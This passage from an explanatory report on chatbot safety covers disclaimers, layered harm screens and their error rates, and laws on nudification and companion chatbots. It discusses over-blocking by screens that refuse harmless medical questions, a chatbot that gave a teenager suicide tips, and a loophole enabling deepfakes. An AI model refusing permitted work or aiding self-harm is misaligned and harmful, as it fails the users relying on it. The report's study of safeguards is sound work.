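People who saw no disclaimer gave an average rating of 3.12 on the same question. Since a missing disclaimer can't have influenced them, the other three averages are poor evidence of how much the disclaimers mattered.

Some participants in Todkar's study took the disclaimer as a sign of honesty. One said it made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence in the information. Todkar calls this a "transparency paradox". Disclaimers may well cause overconfidence, but the study doesn't show that they do, because it measured what people said about their trust, not whether they followed wrong advice.

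In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) had 400 participants answer difficult questions in logic and estimation, then see a model's advice and have the chance to change their answers. The researchers tried adding a disclaimer, highlighting the uncertain parts of the advice, and leaving the final answer for the participant to work out. These changes were only partly successful, because they reduced overreliance but generally did not make people better at following good advice while rejecting bad advice.

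Warnings work better when the model expresses doubt about the particular answer. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more of the questions right. They seem to have improved because they followed fewer wrong answers, though some people still followed them. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

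*U-Lens* (2026), which reviews this research, lists other choices besides wording, including how strongly a model expresses its doubt and which part of the answer the doubt refers to. When a father asks about fever medicine for his child, "I'm not sure" could refer to the dose, the child's age or the advice to drink plenty of water. The father needs to know that it refers to the dose.

A chatbot can also give people sources to check. In a preregistered experiment with 308 participants, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) compared answers with and without explanations and sources. Explanations made people rely more on the model whether it was right or wrong. When the model was wrong, people relied on it less if the answer included sources or if its explanation contradicted itself. This suggests that a chatbot answering a question about a medicine's dose should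 link to the official leaflet rather than add more explanation.

None of these experiments followed people through months of ordinary use. A phrase that makes people stop and think at first may have no effect once they have seen it hundreds of times.

### Warning too often

People gradually stop noticing a message that is always there, an effect researchers call habituation or "banner blindness". The European Commission uses the second term in its guidelines and advises providers to fit their notices to the context. Sharma and colleagues, by contrast, want a disclaimer in every medical answer, though they also want it to vary with the seriousness of the question. Their proposal to vary the disclaimer is more convincing than their proposal to include it every time.

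The figures for the hypothetical chatbot show why. In the developer's tests, most of the dangerous doses came from questions that left out the strength of the medicine. If real questions follow the same pattern, the developer could warn people at four levels of precision:

| Who sees the warning | People warned each week | Dangerous doses among them | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,000,000 | 20 | 1 in 50,000 |
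| Everyone who asks about health | 250,000 | 20 | 1 in 12,500 |
| Everyone who asks about a dose | 10,000 | 20 | 1 in 500 |
| Those who ask about a dose without giving the strength | 2,000 | About 17 | 1 in 120 |

An answer that carries the narrowest warning is more than 400 times as likely to contain a dangerous dose as one that carries the permanent banner. But the narrowest warning misses about three dangerous answers a week, so the developer can't depend on it alone. The banner still has some use because it covers mistakes about history, tax and everything else. However, a user who checks ten answers because of the banner and finds nothing wrong will probably stop checking.

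Too many warnings can also put people off correct answers. On the register's assumption that one in ten people follow a dose without checking the label, 998 people a week follow a safe answer and two follow a dangerous one. A warning that halved both numbers would prevent one dangerous dose a week, but it would also stop 499 people from following safe advice without checking.

Whether this is an improvement depends on what those 499 do instead. If they all read the label, each loses a minute. If just one of them ignores the chatbot, guesses and gives a dangerous dose, the warning has prevented no harm overall. A good notice therefore has to make people doubt the chatbot and direct them to a better source.

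### Four notices for a question about a dose

The developer decided in its register that the chatbot should not state children's doses at all. A critic inside the company might say that a warning would have been enough. Suppose, then, that the chatbot did answer the father's question, "how much fever syrup for 11 kilo kid", and the developer could choose between these invented notices:

| Notice | Wording | Where it appears |
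|---|---|---|
| Permanent banner | "This chatbot can make mistakes. Check its answers." | Below the typing box, at all times |
| Topic banner | "AI wrote this answer. Check its accuracy." | Inside every answer about health |
| Expressed uncertainty | "I'm not sure which strength you have, and the dose depends on it." | At the start of the answer, when the model is unsure |
| Specific warning | "This syrup comes in two strengths, and this chatbot sometimes confuses them. Read the strength on your bottle and ask a pharmacist before giving any." | Directly before the dose |

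Todkar draws on earlier research that divides a warning's effect into the stages of noticing it, understanding it and acting on it. The permanent banner is the easiest of the four to overlook. The topic banner is closer to the dose, so it is easier to notice, but the father still has to work out how to check the dose. DeepSeek now shows Italian users both banners. They are better than nothing, but experiments give little reason to expect either to help much.

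Expressed uncertainty has the best experimental support. Kim and colleagues tested similar wording on medical questions and found that people answered more accurately. But the wording appears only when the model has low confidence in its answer. If the model confuses the two strengths with high confidence, the user gets a wrong answer without the warning. If the developer responds by adding "I'm not sure" to every answer, the phrase becomes a general warning like the banner, and users can't use it to tell which answers are doubtful.

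The specific warning doesn't depend on the model's confidence, because the developer already knows about the fault from its own tests. It describes the danger and gives the father two steps he can take. None of the experiments above tested this exact kind of warning, so the case for it rests more on reasoning than on data. Such a warning also works only for faults the developer has found.

The evidence therefore favours expressing uncertainty when the model's confidence in an answer is low, and giving a specific warning for each serious fault the developer knows of. The permanent banner can stay as a general reminder, but the developer should not rely on it to prevent an overdose.

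Even good notices would not have justified stating the dose. If they halved the number of people who act on a dangerous answer, one person a week, or about fifty a year, would still do so. Referring parents to a pharmacist instead would protect most of them. The notices are more useful in products that have to discuss doses, such as one that reminds adults how to take their own prescriptions.

The developer could test the notices before choosing one. It would show parents a mock conversation and photographs of medicine bottles, and ask how much medicine they would give. Some conversations would give the correct dose and others a wrong one, because if every dose were wrong, a notice that made parents distrust all answers would look like a success.

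Suppose half of the parents follow a wrong dose when they see no notice. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a notice lowers this to 40%, at the usual 5% significance level, the developer needs about 385 parents in each group who see a wrong dose. Testing all four notices against no notice would take about 1,900 such parents, and a similar number who see a right dose. A company with a million weekly users could run a test this large. It should repeat the test with people who have seen the notice every day for a month, since they are most likely to overlook it.

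### Who should do the checking

Supporters argue that warnings respect users' judgement. A nurse who asks about a dose can often recognise an absurd answer, and a parent awake at three in the morning may have nobody else to ask. A chatbot that refuses to answer treats both of them like its least careful user. If it answers with a warning, they can decide how much weight to give the information. When AGCM accepted the commitments, it similarly thought they would let consumers make an informed choice about whether, when and how to use the chatbots.

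Critics reply that warnings shift responsibility to people who cannot check the answers. In its new terms, Mistral tells users to verify the reliability, accuracy and completeness of an answer before relying on it for personal purposes. But a father who asks about a dose of medicine does so because he cannot work it out or check it himself. The notice costs the company almost nothing, but users who take it seriously have to spend time checking every answer. The developer may also know exactly which questions its model gets wrong, yet it has told users only that mistakes are possible.

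Companies also weaken their own warnings when they advertise a chatbot for help with health questions and then tell users not to rely on its answers. A user could reasonably conclude that the advertisement describes the product and that the warning is there only to protect the company legally. Whether such a warning does protect the company in court differs between countries. A court in Hangzhou has considered whether a developer's notice was adequate.

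Warning users that an answer may be wrong is a fair way to share the work of checking when they can check it easily and a mistake would do little damage, as with a recipe or the date of a battle. It is much less fair when checking takes expertise the user lacks. Developers can test any notice by asking whether an ordinary user could follow it. A father can read the strength on a medicine bottle, but he would need a pharmacist's knowledge to follow the instruction "check the accuracy of this answer" when the answer is about a dose.

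Safety engineers generally prefer removing a hazard or putting a barrier in front of it to relying on a warning label. The same preference makes sense for chatbots. If the chatbot can be made to ask which bottle the father is holding, the developer should not leave him to discover the mistake himself.

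## Screening prompts and answers for harm

A screen is an automated check on what a user types or what the system answers. A simple one is enough for the father's question. Whenever a message asks for a child's dose, the software can discard the model's answer and show a fixed reply that refers the user to a pharmacist. The screen may also catch a few questions about worming tablets for a puppy, but this does little harm. Suicide, violence and abuse are harder to screen for because people mention them for many innocent reasons, and either missing a real danger or blocking a harmless message can do serious harm.

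### One message and six layers

Suppose a woman tells the chatbot that she sees no reason to go on, and forty messages later asks, "how do i leave my dog to my sister".

The developer's written policy determines what every later check looks for. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the system card for a product that carries out tasks online, describes a single classification of biological threats that the company uses to train the model, build its screens and pick accounts for human review. The classification distinguishes help that is unlikely to have any legitimate use, help that could serve either a vaccine or a weapon, and general explanations. A policy on suicide needs similar categories, such as past thoughts, present thoughts and a plan. If the policy doesn't list giving away a pet as a possible warning sign, later checks will probably miss it.

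A prompt screen scores the woman's message before the model answers. It can be a small, cheap model, and it adds little delay. If it checks only her latest message, which is an ordinary question about inheritance, it lets the message through.

The chatbot's main model also reads the user's earlier messages. If its developer has trained it well, it may answer briefly and ask whether she is safe. This adds no delay and doesn't require another model or person to read the conversation, but it depends on the same model whose mistakes the developer is trying to catch.

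Another screen checks the answer. It can stop a dangerous reply to a harmless question, such as a wrong dose for the father's child, which checking his prompt would not have revealed. It would allow a correct explanation of wills. The software can finish the check before showing the answer, which makes the user wait, or check the answer as it appears and risk withdrawing text the user has already seen. *PGuard* (2026) presents a screen for checking answers as they stream. Screens can also read the model's internal activity instead of its words. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* mentions these "activation classifiers", which the company added for GPT-5.6 to detect cyber abuse.

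A check on the whole conversation can connect the mention of the dog with the earlier despair. It takes more computation, because a screen that rereads everything after each of forty messages reads 820 messages instead of forty. It also misses anything she wrote last week in a separate chat. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to another. A specially trained model writes them, and OpenAI says it keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. Even so, the company is storing notes about some users' worst moments, and a mistaken note could affect later conversations.

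Finally, staff can review an account. OpenAI's work on biological threats suggests that somebody building a weapon would have to question the model for weeks or months, so the pattern may be clearer across the account than in any one chat. The company bans such users and says it may report them to the police in extreme cases. Review of this kind is usually too slow to help someone in immediate danger.

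| Layer | What it can catch | What it misses | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written policy | Nothing by itself, but it defines harm for the other layers | Dangers that nobody thought of | Experts' time |
| Screen on the prompt | Openly dangerous messages | Meaning that depends on earlier messages | A short delay |
| Trained behaviour | Danger that is clear from the context | The model's own blind spots | Training; no extra delay |
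| Screen on the answer | A dangerous answer to a harmless question | A harmless answer to someone in danger | A longer delay, or withdrawn text |
| Conversation check | Signs spread over many messages | Signs in other chats, unless the developer stores them | Repeated reading; stored notes about health |
| Account review | Patterns over weeks | Emergencies | Salaries; strangers read private messages |

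Determined people can defeat any kind of filter, which is a good reason to use several. But a company that builds on a developer's model can't assume that all of the developer's filters will cover its product. The pharmacy should ask which filters work through the developer interface and add its own to replace any that don't.

### How a developer builds a screen

Starting from its policy, the developer collects examples of harmful and harmless messages, and people label each one. A training program then adjusts a classifier, a model that sorts text or images into categories, until its output matches the labels as closely as possible. The classifier gives each new message a score, say between 0 and 1, and the developer chooses a threshold above which the system treats a message as possibly dangerous.

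Experts disagree about which conversations are dangerous and when the danger begins. Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, had five psychologists label 662 simulated conversations for signs that the user might harm themselves or somebody else. Where at least two of them saw a risk, they agreed on the message where it began in only 61% of conversations. The researchers, most of whom work for Sword Health, then measured how well their own screen matched the labels. With the same screen and the same conversations, precision for threats to other people was 84% if one psychologist's concern was enough to count a conversation as dangerous, and 55% if it took a majority.

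Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly harmful. Recall is the share of truly harmful cases that the screen catches. The false-alarm rate, which people often confuse with precision, is the share of harmless cases that the screen flags. Choosing a threshold means trading these against one another, as in this invented example for a million weekly users, 1,500 of whom show signs of suicidal planning:

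| Threshold | Recall | False-alarm rate | True cases flagged | Others flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60% | 0.1% | 900 | About 1,000 | About 47% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 1% | 1,350 | 9,985 | About 12% |
| 0.2 | 98% | 5% | 1,470 | 49,925 | About 3% |

Whether a threshold in the table is acceptable depends on how the developer will use it. A developer that only wants to display a helpline number might accept the lowest threshold, while one that intends to call the police should reject all three.

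### Finding 1,500 people among a million

The figure of 1,500 comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT now has more than 900 million weekly users, so the same share would be at least 1.35 million people a week.

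At the middle threshold, the hypothetical developer's screen gives

1,500 × 90% = 1,350 true cases

998,500 × 1% = 9,985 false alarms

1,350 ÷ (1,350 + 9,985) = about 12% precision

Nearly nine in ten of the people the screen flags are not planning suicide, even though it correctly clears 99% of the people who are not. This happens because harmless cases far outnumber harmful ones, as with the automated graders of rare errors.

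A second check can repair much of this. Since it only has to examine the 11,335 people already flagged, the developer can afford a slower model that reads the whole conversation and reasons about it. Suppose it keeps 95% of the true cases and clears 95% of the false ones:

1,350 × 95% = about 1,283 true cases

9,985 × 5% = about 499 false alarms

1,283 ÷ (1,283 + 499) = about 72% precision

1,283 ÷ 1,500 = 85.5% recall

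The two checks together miss about 217 people, compared with 150 for the first alone.

This calculation optimistically assumes that the checks err independently, meaning that the second is as accurate on the people the first has flagged as on people in general. But the first screen's false alarms are the confusing cases, such as novelists, grieving relatives and teenagers who say that an exam will kill them. If the developer trained both checks on the same examples, the second may well make the same mistakes. If it clears only 60% of the false alarms instead of 95%, then 3,994 remain and precision falls to about 24%. The developer therefore has to test the second check on cases that the first has flagged.

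As with error rates, the unit matters. The example's false-alarm rate is 1% per user per week. To stay at that rate when each user sends fifty harmless messages a week, the screen can wrongly flag only about one message in 5,000.

The precision measured in a published test rarely holds in a real product. The screen that Areias and colleagues tested works much like the one in the example, with a light classifier followed by a model that reasons about whatever the classifier flags. It reached 92% recall and 92% precision, but about two thirds of the test conversations were dangerous, and it flagged 15% of the safe ones. Among a million users of whom 1,500 were in danger, the same rates would produce about 1,380 true cases and 150,000 false alarms, a precision below 1%. That estimate is too pessimistic, because even the safe test conversations came from people's accounts of their mental health,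 and requests for recipes would cause fewer false alarms. On a separate set of prompts, the screen wrongly flagged only 2%. Still, a buyer who is given a precision figure should ask how common danger was in the test.

### Published results

The best-known figures, which OpenAI published in October 2025, measure how ChatGPT answers, not how well its screens detect danger. The company tested an updated GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. Automated graders found that 91% of its answers followed OpenAI's policy, compared with 77% for the previous version. The share rose from 27% to 92% for conversations showing signs of psychosis, mania and similar problems, and from 50% to 97% for those showing emotional reliance on the chatbot. Clinicians who compared answers about suicide and self-harm found 52% fewer undesirable ones from the updated model than from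 the older GPT-4o.

OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty, so the 9% of answers that failed doesn't measure how often suicidal users got a bad answer. OpenAI also estimates that the update cut undesirable answers about self-harm in real traffic by 65%, but doesn't state how common they were before. The clinicians agreed on whether an answer was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time. The estimate of 0.15% depends on the recall and false-alarm rate of OpenAI's detection, and the company gave neither. It warns that the estimate may change materially as its methods improve.

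Long conversations seem to have remained a weakness. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations. In May 2026 it reported that new safeguards had improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 16% in those about harm to others. A score can't exceed 100%, so one that rose by 50% must have started at 67% or lower. The May test was probably much harder than the October one, or measured something else. For danger that becomes clear only across separate conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% on suicide and self-harm and by 52% on harm to others. Without the starting scores, readers can't tell how often the model still fails.

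OpenAI also had graders rate the safety summaries, which scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. The gap matters because a relevant but false note about someone's state of mind is worse than no note.

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on detection, drawn from 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot. Several of the researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. A language model reread the conversations and picked out 800 that might involve suicide or self-injury. Ash's own safety classifier had caught 456 of these. Clinicians read the other 344 and confirmed a risk in 80. Even if all 456 were genuine, the classifier's recall among the 800 was at most 85% (456 of 536).

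Ash's main model, the next layer, offered a crisis line or similar help on its own in 77 of the 80 conversations the classifier missed. The three failures all involved self-injury rather than suicide. In one, the user did not get a helpline number until two conversations later. This is the best evidence for layers in any of these studies, because it shows one layer catching real cases that another had missed.

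The same study shows how the rarity of harmful cases limits what a developer can learn. Clinicians also read 600 conversations picked at random and found six that involved a risk. The language model had flagged all six and five others, which gives 100% recall and 55% precision. With only six cases, though, the true recall could plausibly be as low as 54%. Stamatis and colleagues chose a setting that favoured recall, which makes sense when clinicians review the flags afterwards.

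Recall can differ sharply between kinds of risk. *MHDash* (2026) tested eight models on conversations about mental health. Two classifiers trained for the task recognised 87% and 90% of conversations about suicidal thoughts but none of those about suicide attempts. The general language models recognised 63% to 74% of the conversations about suicidal thoughts and exactly 50% of those about attempts. Their identical scores on attempts suggest that the test contained very few, so the 50% figure is rough, but it is still alarming that the two classifiers recognised none.

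A screen can also flag danger too late. The one in Areias and colleagues' study caught 92% of dangerous conversations but only 57% of dangerous individual messages. In about a fifth of the dangerous conversations, it flagged the danger at least two messages later than the psychologists did. Its accuracy didn't fall in longer conversations, but only 47 conversations had nineteen or more turns, too few to settle the question.

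Screens can also be much weaker in some languages. *To Lie or Not to Lie* (2026) tested several of them on 669,280 prompts that asked for false stories. One version of Llama Guard, a screen that anyone can download, flagged fewer than 10% of the prompts in Igbo, a major Nigerian language, but often 30% to 50% or more in other languages. By the study's demanding standard, a good screen would flag every prompt. A screen's policy may not treat every false story as harmful, but that wouldn't explain the gap between languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), which relied on human raters, found a smaller difference, with safeguards tending to be slightly weaker outside English.

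Developers often publish only the more flattering of a screen's two error rates, which are the share of harmful cases it misses and the share of harmless ones it flags. CADE's *OpenAI deploys new safeguards for AI models to curb biothreat risks* reports that a monitor for two of the company's 2025 models, o3 and o4-mini, blocked 98.7% of risky prompts about biological and chemical threats in a simulated test. A screen could score 100% on that measure by blocking every question about biology or chemistry, including the harmless ones. A screen that never flags anything has no false alarms, so *BabelSafe* (2026), which compares eleven multilingual screens, highlights a low false-alarm rate only if the screen also catches at least half of the harmful cases.

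### What to do after a flag

A flag means only that a prompt or answer may be harmful, and the developer still has to decide what the user will see. That decision should depend on how likely the flag is to be right and what happens if it is wrong.

A refusal is the simplest response, and it suits a request for help with a weapon. For the woman with the dog, it could be the worst response, because it ends the conversation just when she might have accepted help. A refusal from a screen also tends to be worse than one from the model. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested screens placed in front of language models and found that a stock refusal replaced the more useful explanation the model would have given.

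The chatbot can also answer only part of a request. In OpenAI's version, called "safe completion," the model withholds the dangerous part of the answer and helps with the rest where it can do so safely. The chatbot could tell the woman that a will is the usual way to leave a pet to someone, then return to what she wrote earlier.

Developers can also pass the message to a different model. OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would send sensitive conversations to models that reason before answering. Some users objected when the switching began. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the switching was temporary and happened one message at a time, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. Most people won't think to ask, so a short notice would be more honest,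 though somebody in distress would also learn from it that a system had flagged their message as sensitive.

The developer can instead keep the same model and give it instructions for the situation. Areias and colleagues did this whenever their screen confirmed a danger, and psychologists compared the replies with those the model gave without the instructions. The estimated chance of a proper response rose from 63% to 88% for GPT-5-chat and from 28% to 87% for Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller open model. The psychologists agreed only moderately about what counted as proper, but their disagreement alone is unlikely to explain Qwen's improvement of 59 percentage points.

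Showing a helpline number does little harm if the screen is wrong, so the developer could do it for all 11,335 people whom the first check flags. But having a person review all those conversations, at ten minutes each, would take about 1,900 hours a week, or 47 full-time employees. Reviewing only the conversations still flagged after the second check would take about 300 hours, or seven or eight employees. It would also spare some 9,500 people from having a stranger read their private messages needlessly. The developer's crisis protocol should set out what the reviewer does next, and a child may need different treatment from an adult.

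### Questions that screens block by mistake

Screening can also harm users by blocking harmless questions. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* tested two screens that each stopped more than 98% of harmful medical questions. Llama Guard also blocked 6.4% of the harmless clinical ones, while ShieldGemma blocked 1.3%. If the hypothetical chatbot's 250,000 weekly health users each asked one harmless clinical question, Llama Guard would turn away 16,000 of them and ShieldGemma 3,250. Ordinary questions are probably easier to classify than the ones in the test, so the real numbers should be lower.

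Both screens caught nearly all the harmful questions, so blocking the extra 12,750 users would have added almost no safety. OpenAI reports a similar result in its *Safety overview GPT‑6 Astra*, where the newer model handled unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer harmless ones. As the thresholds show, any one screen involves a trade-off between catching harmful questions and allowing harmless ones, but a better screen improves both. A developer that says safety requires over-blocking should have to show that it looked for a better screen.

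Sexual content is hard to filter because the same words and images serve different purposes. A filter that blocks every mention of sex stops a teenager from asking about contraception, and may stop a woman from describing an assault she wants to report. An image filter that blocks all nudity interferes with breast-cancer screening and life drawing.

Political content is also hard to screen because a journalist checking a false claim about an election has to repeat it, as does a propagandist spreading it. A screen that reacts to the claim itself will block both. Over-blocking can also look partisan if it affects one side's slogans more than the other's, even when nobody intended it. Chinese law prohibits some political content, so developers there have a legal reason to block more.

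Overly strict screening most hurts people with an unusual but legitimate reason to discuss a dangerous subject, such as nurses, crime novelists and survivors of abuse. Screens can also learn to raise the "unsafe" score for a non-Latin script alone, as *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes. This could happen if most of the training examples in, say, Arabic were harmful. HaloGuard's multilingual training data was built to remove this shortcut. The paper also reports that some prompts labelled harmful in a standard English test set are safe under HaloGuard's own policy, so part of any measured error may come from the test itself.

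Developers can measure over-blocking with collections such as XSTest and OR-Bench, which contain harmless prompts that look dangerous. *PGuard* uses both and adds ordinary user traffic. This combination is sensible because developers can use the tricky prompts to find which harmless questions a screen blocks, and the ordinary traffic to measure how many users this affects. Developers should break the results down by language and subject, and let users report a wrong refusal with one click. A lack of complaints is weak evidence that a screen is working well, because people often just leave when it blocks them.

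### Outputs that the law forbids

Developers decide for themselves what to block on most subjects, but sexual images are the main exception. An EU ban on "nudification" took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The ban covers AI systems that produce realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material.

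The ban can cover a general image generator even if its maker never wanted anyone to use it to produce such material. Under the text adopted by the European Parliament and Council, a company may not put a system on the market if producing such material is its intended purpose. The same applies if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that takes no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

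The regulation's preamble lists measures that could count as safeguards, including cleaned training data, trained refusals, screens on prompts and outputs, and ways for people to report abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. Neither the preamble nor the ban itself sets a minimum recall, so a developer will need dated test results to defend the level it chooses. It also has to respond when somebody reports a way around the safeguards. Professional users break the ban only if they use a system to make such material intentionally.

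The legislators tried to limit over-blocking. The ban on intimate images doesn't cover cartoons, artistic nudes that don't realistically depict an identifiable person, or edits that don't change how much of the body is exposed, such as a new background. Medical images and virtual fitting rooms remain lawful with consent, and doctors may use such systems in an emergency when the patient can't consent. A developer could still comply by blocking all nudity, since the regulation doesn't require it to permit any of these uses. That would be the cheapest course for a general chatbot, but it would prevent doctors and artists from using the chatbot for lawful work.

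The duty has to continue after launch, because safety tests run before an update cannot detect the problems it introduces. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026) reports that updates to the image-editing tools in Grok, xAI's chatbot, opened a loophole that let users make obscene deepfake images of innocent people.

It is too early to judge how well authorities will enforce the ban. Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear* called enforcement the real challenge, because national authorities, the AI Office and the Commission must coordinate. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). Euronews' *EU ban on sexualised AI deepfakes takes effect* (2026) reports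 that the Commission is also asking Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such apps from spreading on their platforms.

In the United States, child sexual abuse material is illegal whether or not AI made it, and developers who find it on their services have to report it. Many companies look for known images by comparing digital fingerprints, called hashes, with lists kept by authorised hotlines. A newly generated image is not on any list, so companies need a classifier to recognise it. According to its *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025), OpenAI uses a classifier from the child-safety organisation Thorn and blocklists from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline.

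The law that forbids these images also makes it hard to test whether a screen stops them. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, explain that American developers generally may not train a model on such material, and that generating it deliberately is a crime even as a test. No standard test set exists. Some developers test with harmless substitutes, and others avoid testing. Developers still need a screen after cleaning the training data, because models can combine things they learned separately. In the paper's demonstration, a model trained on pictures of blonde people and pictures of people in glasses produced blonde people in glasses, though its training data included no such pictures.

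The EU regulation leaves more room for testing. Its preamble says the ban should not prevent legitimate evaluation of whether a system complies, where national law provides a defence for it. Kale and colleagues want American policymakers to create a similar route for vetted institutions to test models securely. Until such a route exists, an American developer can report how often its screen stops the substitutes but can't lawfully test it on the real material.

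## Protecting users in crisis and children

A screen can flag the woman who asked about leaving her dog to her sister, but it can't determine what the chatbot should do next. It may also flag nothing while a user slowly becomes dependent on the chatbot. For example, a fourteen-year-old might tell the chatbot every night that nobody at school likes her. After two months of kind replies, she might stop answering her only friend's messages because the chatbot is easier company.

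A banner with a reminder to check the answers would not help her, since none of them was false. It would do little more for a man in a manic episode who believes that only the chatbot understands him. Warnings depend on the user's judgement, which may be immature in a child and impaired in someone who is ill. The Hawaii Legislature, in *Relating to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), raised similar concerns about simulated companionship, features that prolong use, and minors who rely on chatbots for mental health support that the systems are not capable of providing.

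### California's SB 243

California's SB 243 has applied since 1 January 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*. The law (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 243*, 2025) covers "companion chatbots", meaning AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, for instance by sustaining a relationship across several conversations. A company can't avoid the law just by calling its product an assistant, because the definition depends on what the chatbot can do. A general chatbot that remembers its users probably qualifies.

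SB 243 exempts bots used only for customer service or other business purposes, video-game characters that can discuss only the game, and simple voice-controlled speakers. The pharmacy's chatbot is probably exempt, though it could fall outside the word "only" if lonely customers began to confide in it. The law's duties fall on the operator, meaning whoever makes the chatbot available to users in California. A developer that only sells access to its model therefore has no direct duty under the law, but a company that builds a companion chatbot on that model does.

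An operator must disclose that its chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must always disclose that the chatbot is an AI, and at least every three hours of continuous use it must remind the minor to take a break and repeat that the chatbot isn't human. It must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and against the chatbot telling a minor to engage in sexual conduct. These extra duties apply only when the operator "knows" the user's age, which gives companies a reason not to ask how old their users are.

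The rule on suicide protects adults as well as children. Operators may not let a chatbot talk to anyone unless they maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Operators must publish details of the protocol, but the law sets no minimum for how many of these users they have to recognise.

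From July 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many referrals they made and what protocols they use. The number of referrals will be hard to interpret. A high number could mean that many users were in crisis or that screening raised many false alarms, and it won't show how many people needed a referral and didn't get one.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees and the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation. If a court counted each missed reminder separately, a minor who chatted for nine hours without one could claim $3,000, but would have to show that the omission caused an injury.

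### Other states and Adam's Law

Twelve states have passed laws on companion chatbots, as Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) explain in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) reproduces New York's law, the oldest of the three.

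| | New York | California (SB 243) | Hawaii |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | November 2025 | January 2026 | July 2026 |
| Chatbots covered | Those that remember users, ask unprompted emotional questions and sustain a personal dialogue | Those capable of meeting social needs | Those with the same three features as in New York |
| AI notice for all users | At the start (once a day is enough) and every three hours | If a reasonable person would be misled | If a reasonable person would be misled |
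| Extra rules for minors | None | AI notice, three-hourly break reminders, limits on sexual content | Permanent AI notice, or one at the start plus hourly break reminders; limits on sexual content; no rewards at unpredictable intervals; screen-time tools |
| Suicidal thoughts | Detection and referral | Published protocol and referral | Protocol and referral |
| Enforcement | Attorney general; up to $15,000 a day | Injured people can sue | No private right to sue |

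New York's definition is narrower than California's because it covers only chatbots with all three features, so it might not cover a general chatbot that never brings up feelings. Hawaii's law states that it does not make a model's developer liable when another company's companion chatbot breaks the rules.

Some of the 2027 laws go further. Oregon will require additional intervention, based on clinical best practice, when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis resources. It will also let people sue for $1,000 per violation, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). Connecticut will forbid a company to offer minors an AI companion if the company could reasonably foresee that the companion is capable of certain harmful interactions. Tennessee took a narrower approach in July 2026, banning AI systems from posing as licensed mental health professionals.

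California has already passed a stricter law for children, Adam's Law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. According to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026), it is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT. OpenAI supported the bill.

*SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026) limits children to one hour per session and two hours a day unless a parent changes the settings. It also requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from simulating romantic interest in a child, flattering the child excessively or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. These measures would help a lonely fourteen-year-old more than a reminder every three hours, which she might never see.

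Most of these duties start on 1 July 2027. But Adam's Law also deletes SB 243's special duties towards known minors, without setting a later date for that change. On California's usual timetable, those duties would end on 1 January 2027, leaving a six-month gap. A careful operator should keep the reminders and other protections in place during that gap.

Trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier version of the law as too prescriptive and burdensome, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Another group argued that the costs would fall disproportionately on startups. The final law partly addresses that objection by exempting operators with revenue below $500 million from its independent audits until 2032.

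### Responding to someone in danger

These laws require a crisis protocol but leave most of its content to the operator. The example of the woman with the dog can show what the operator has to decide.

The chatbot first has to recognise the risk. Besides using the screens already described, it can ask the user directly whether she is thinking about killing herself. Crisis counsellors do this, and research has generally found that asking does not plant the idea. She may not answer truthfully, so the chatbot should still take the earlier warning signs into account if she says no. It should not ask everyone who mentions a bad day, because users would learn to avoid the subject.

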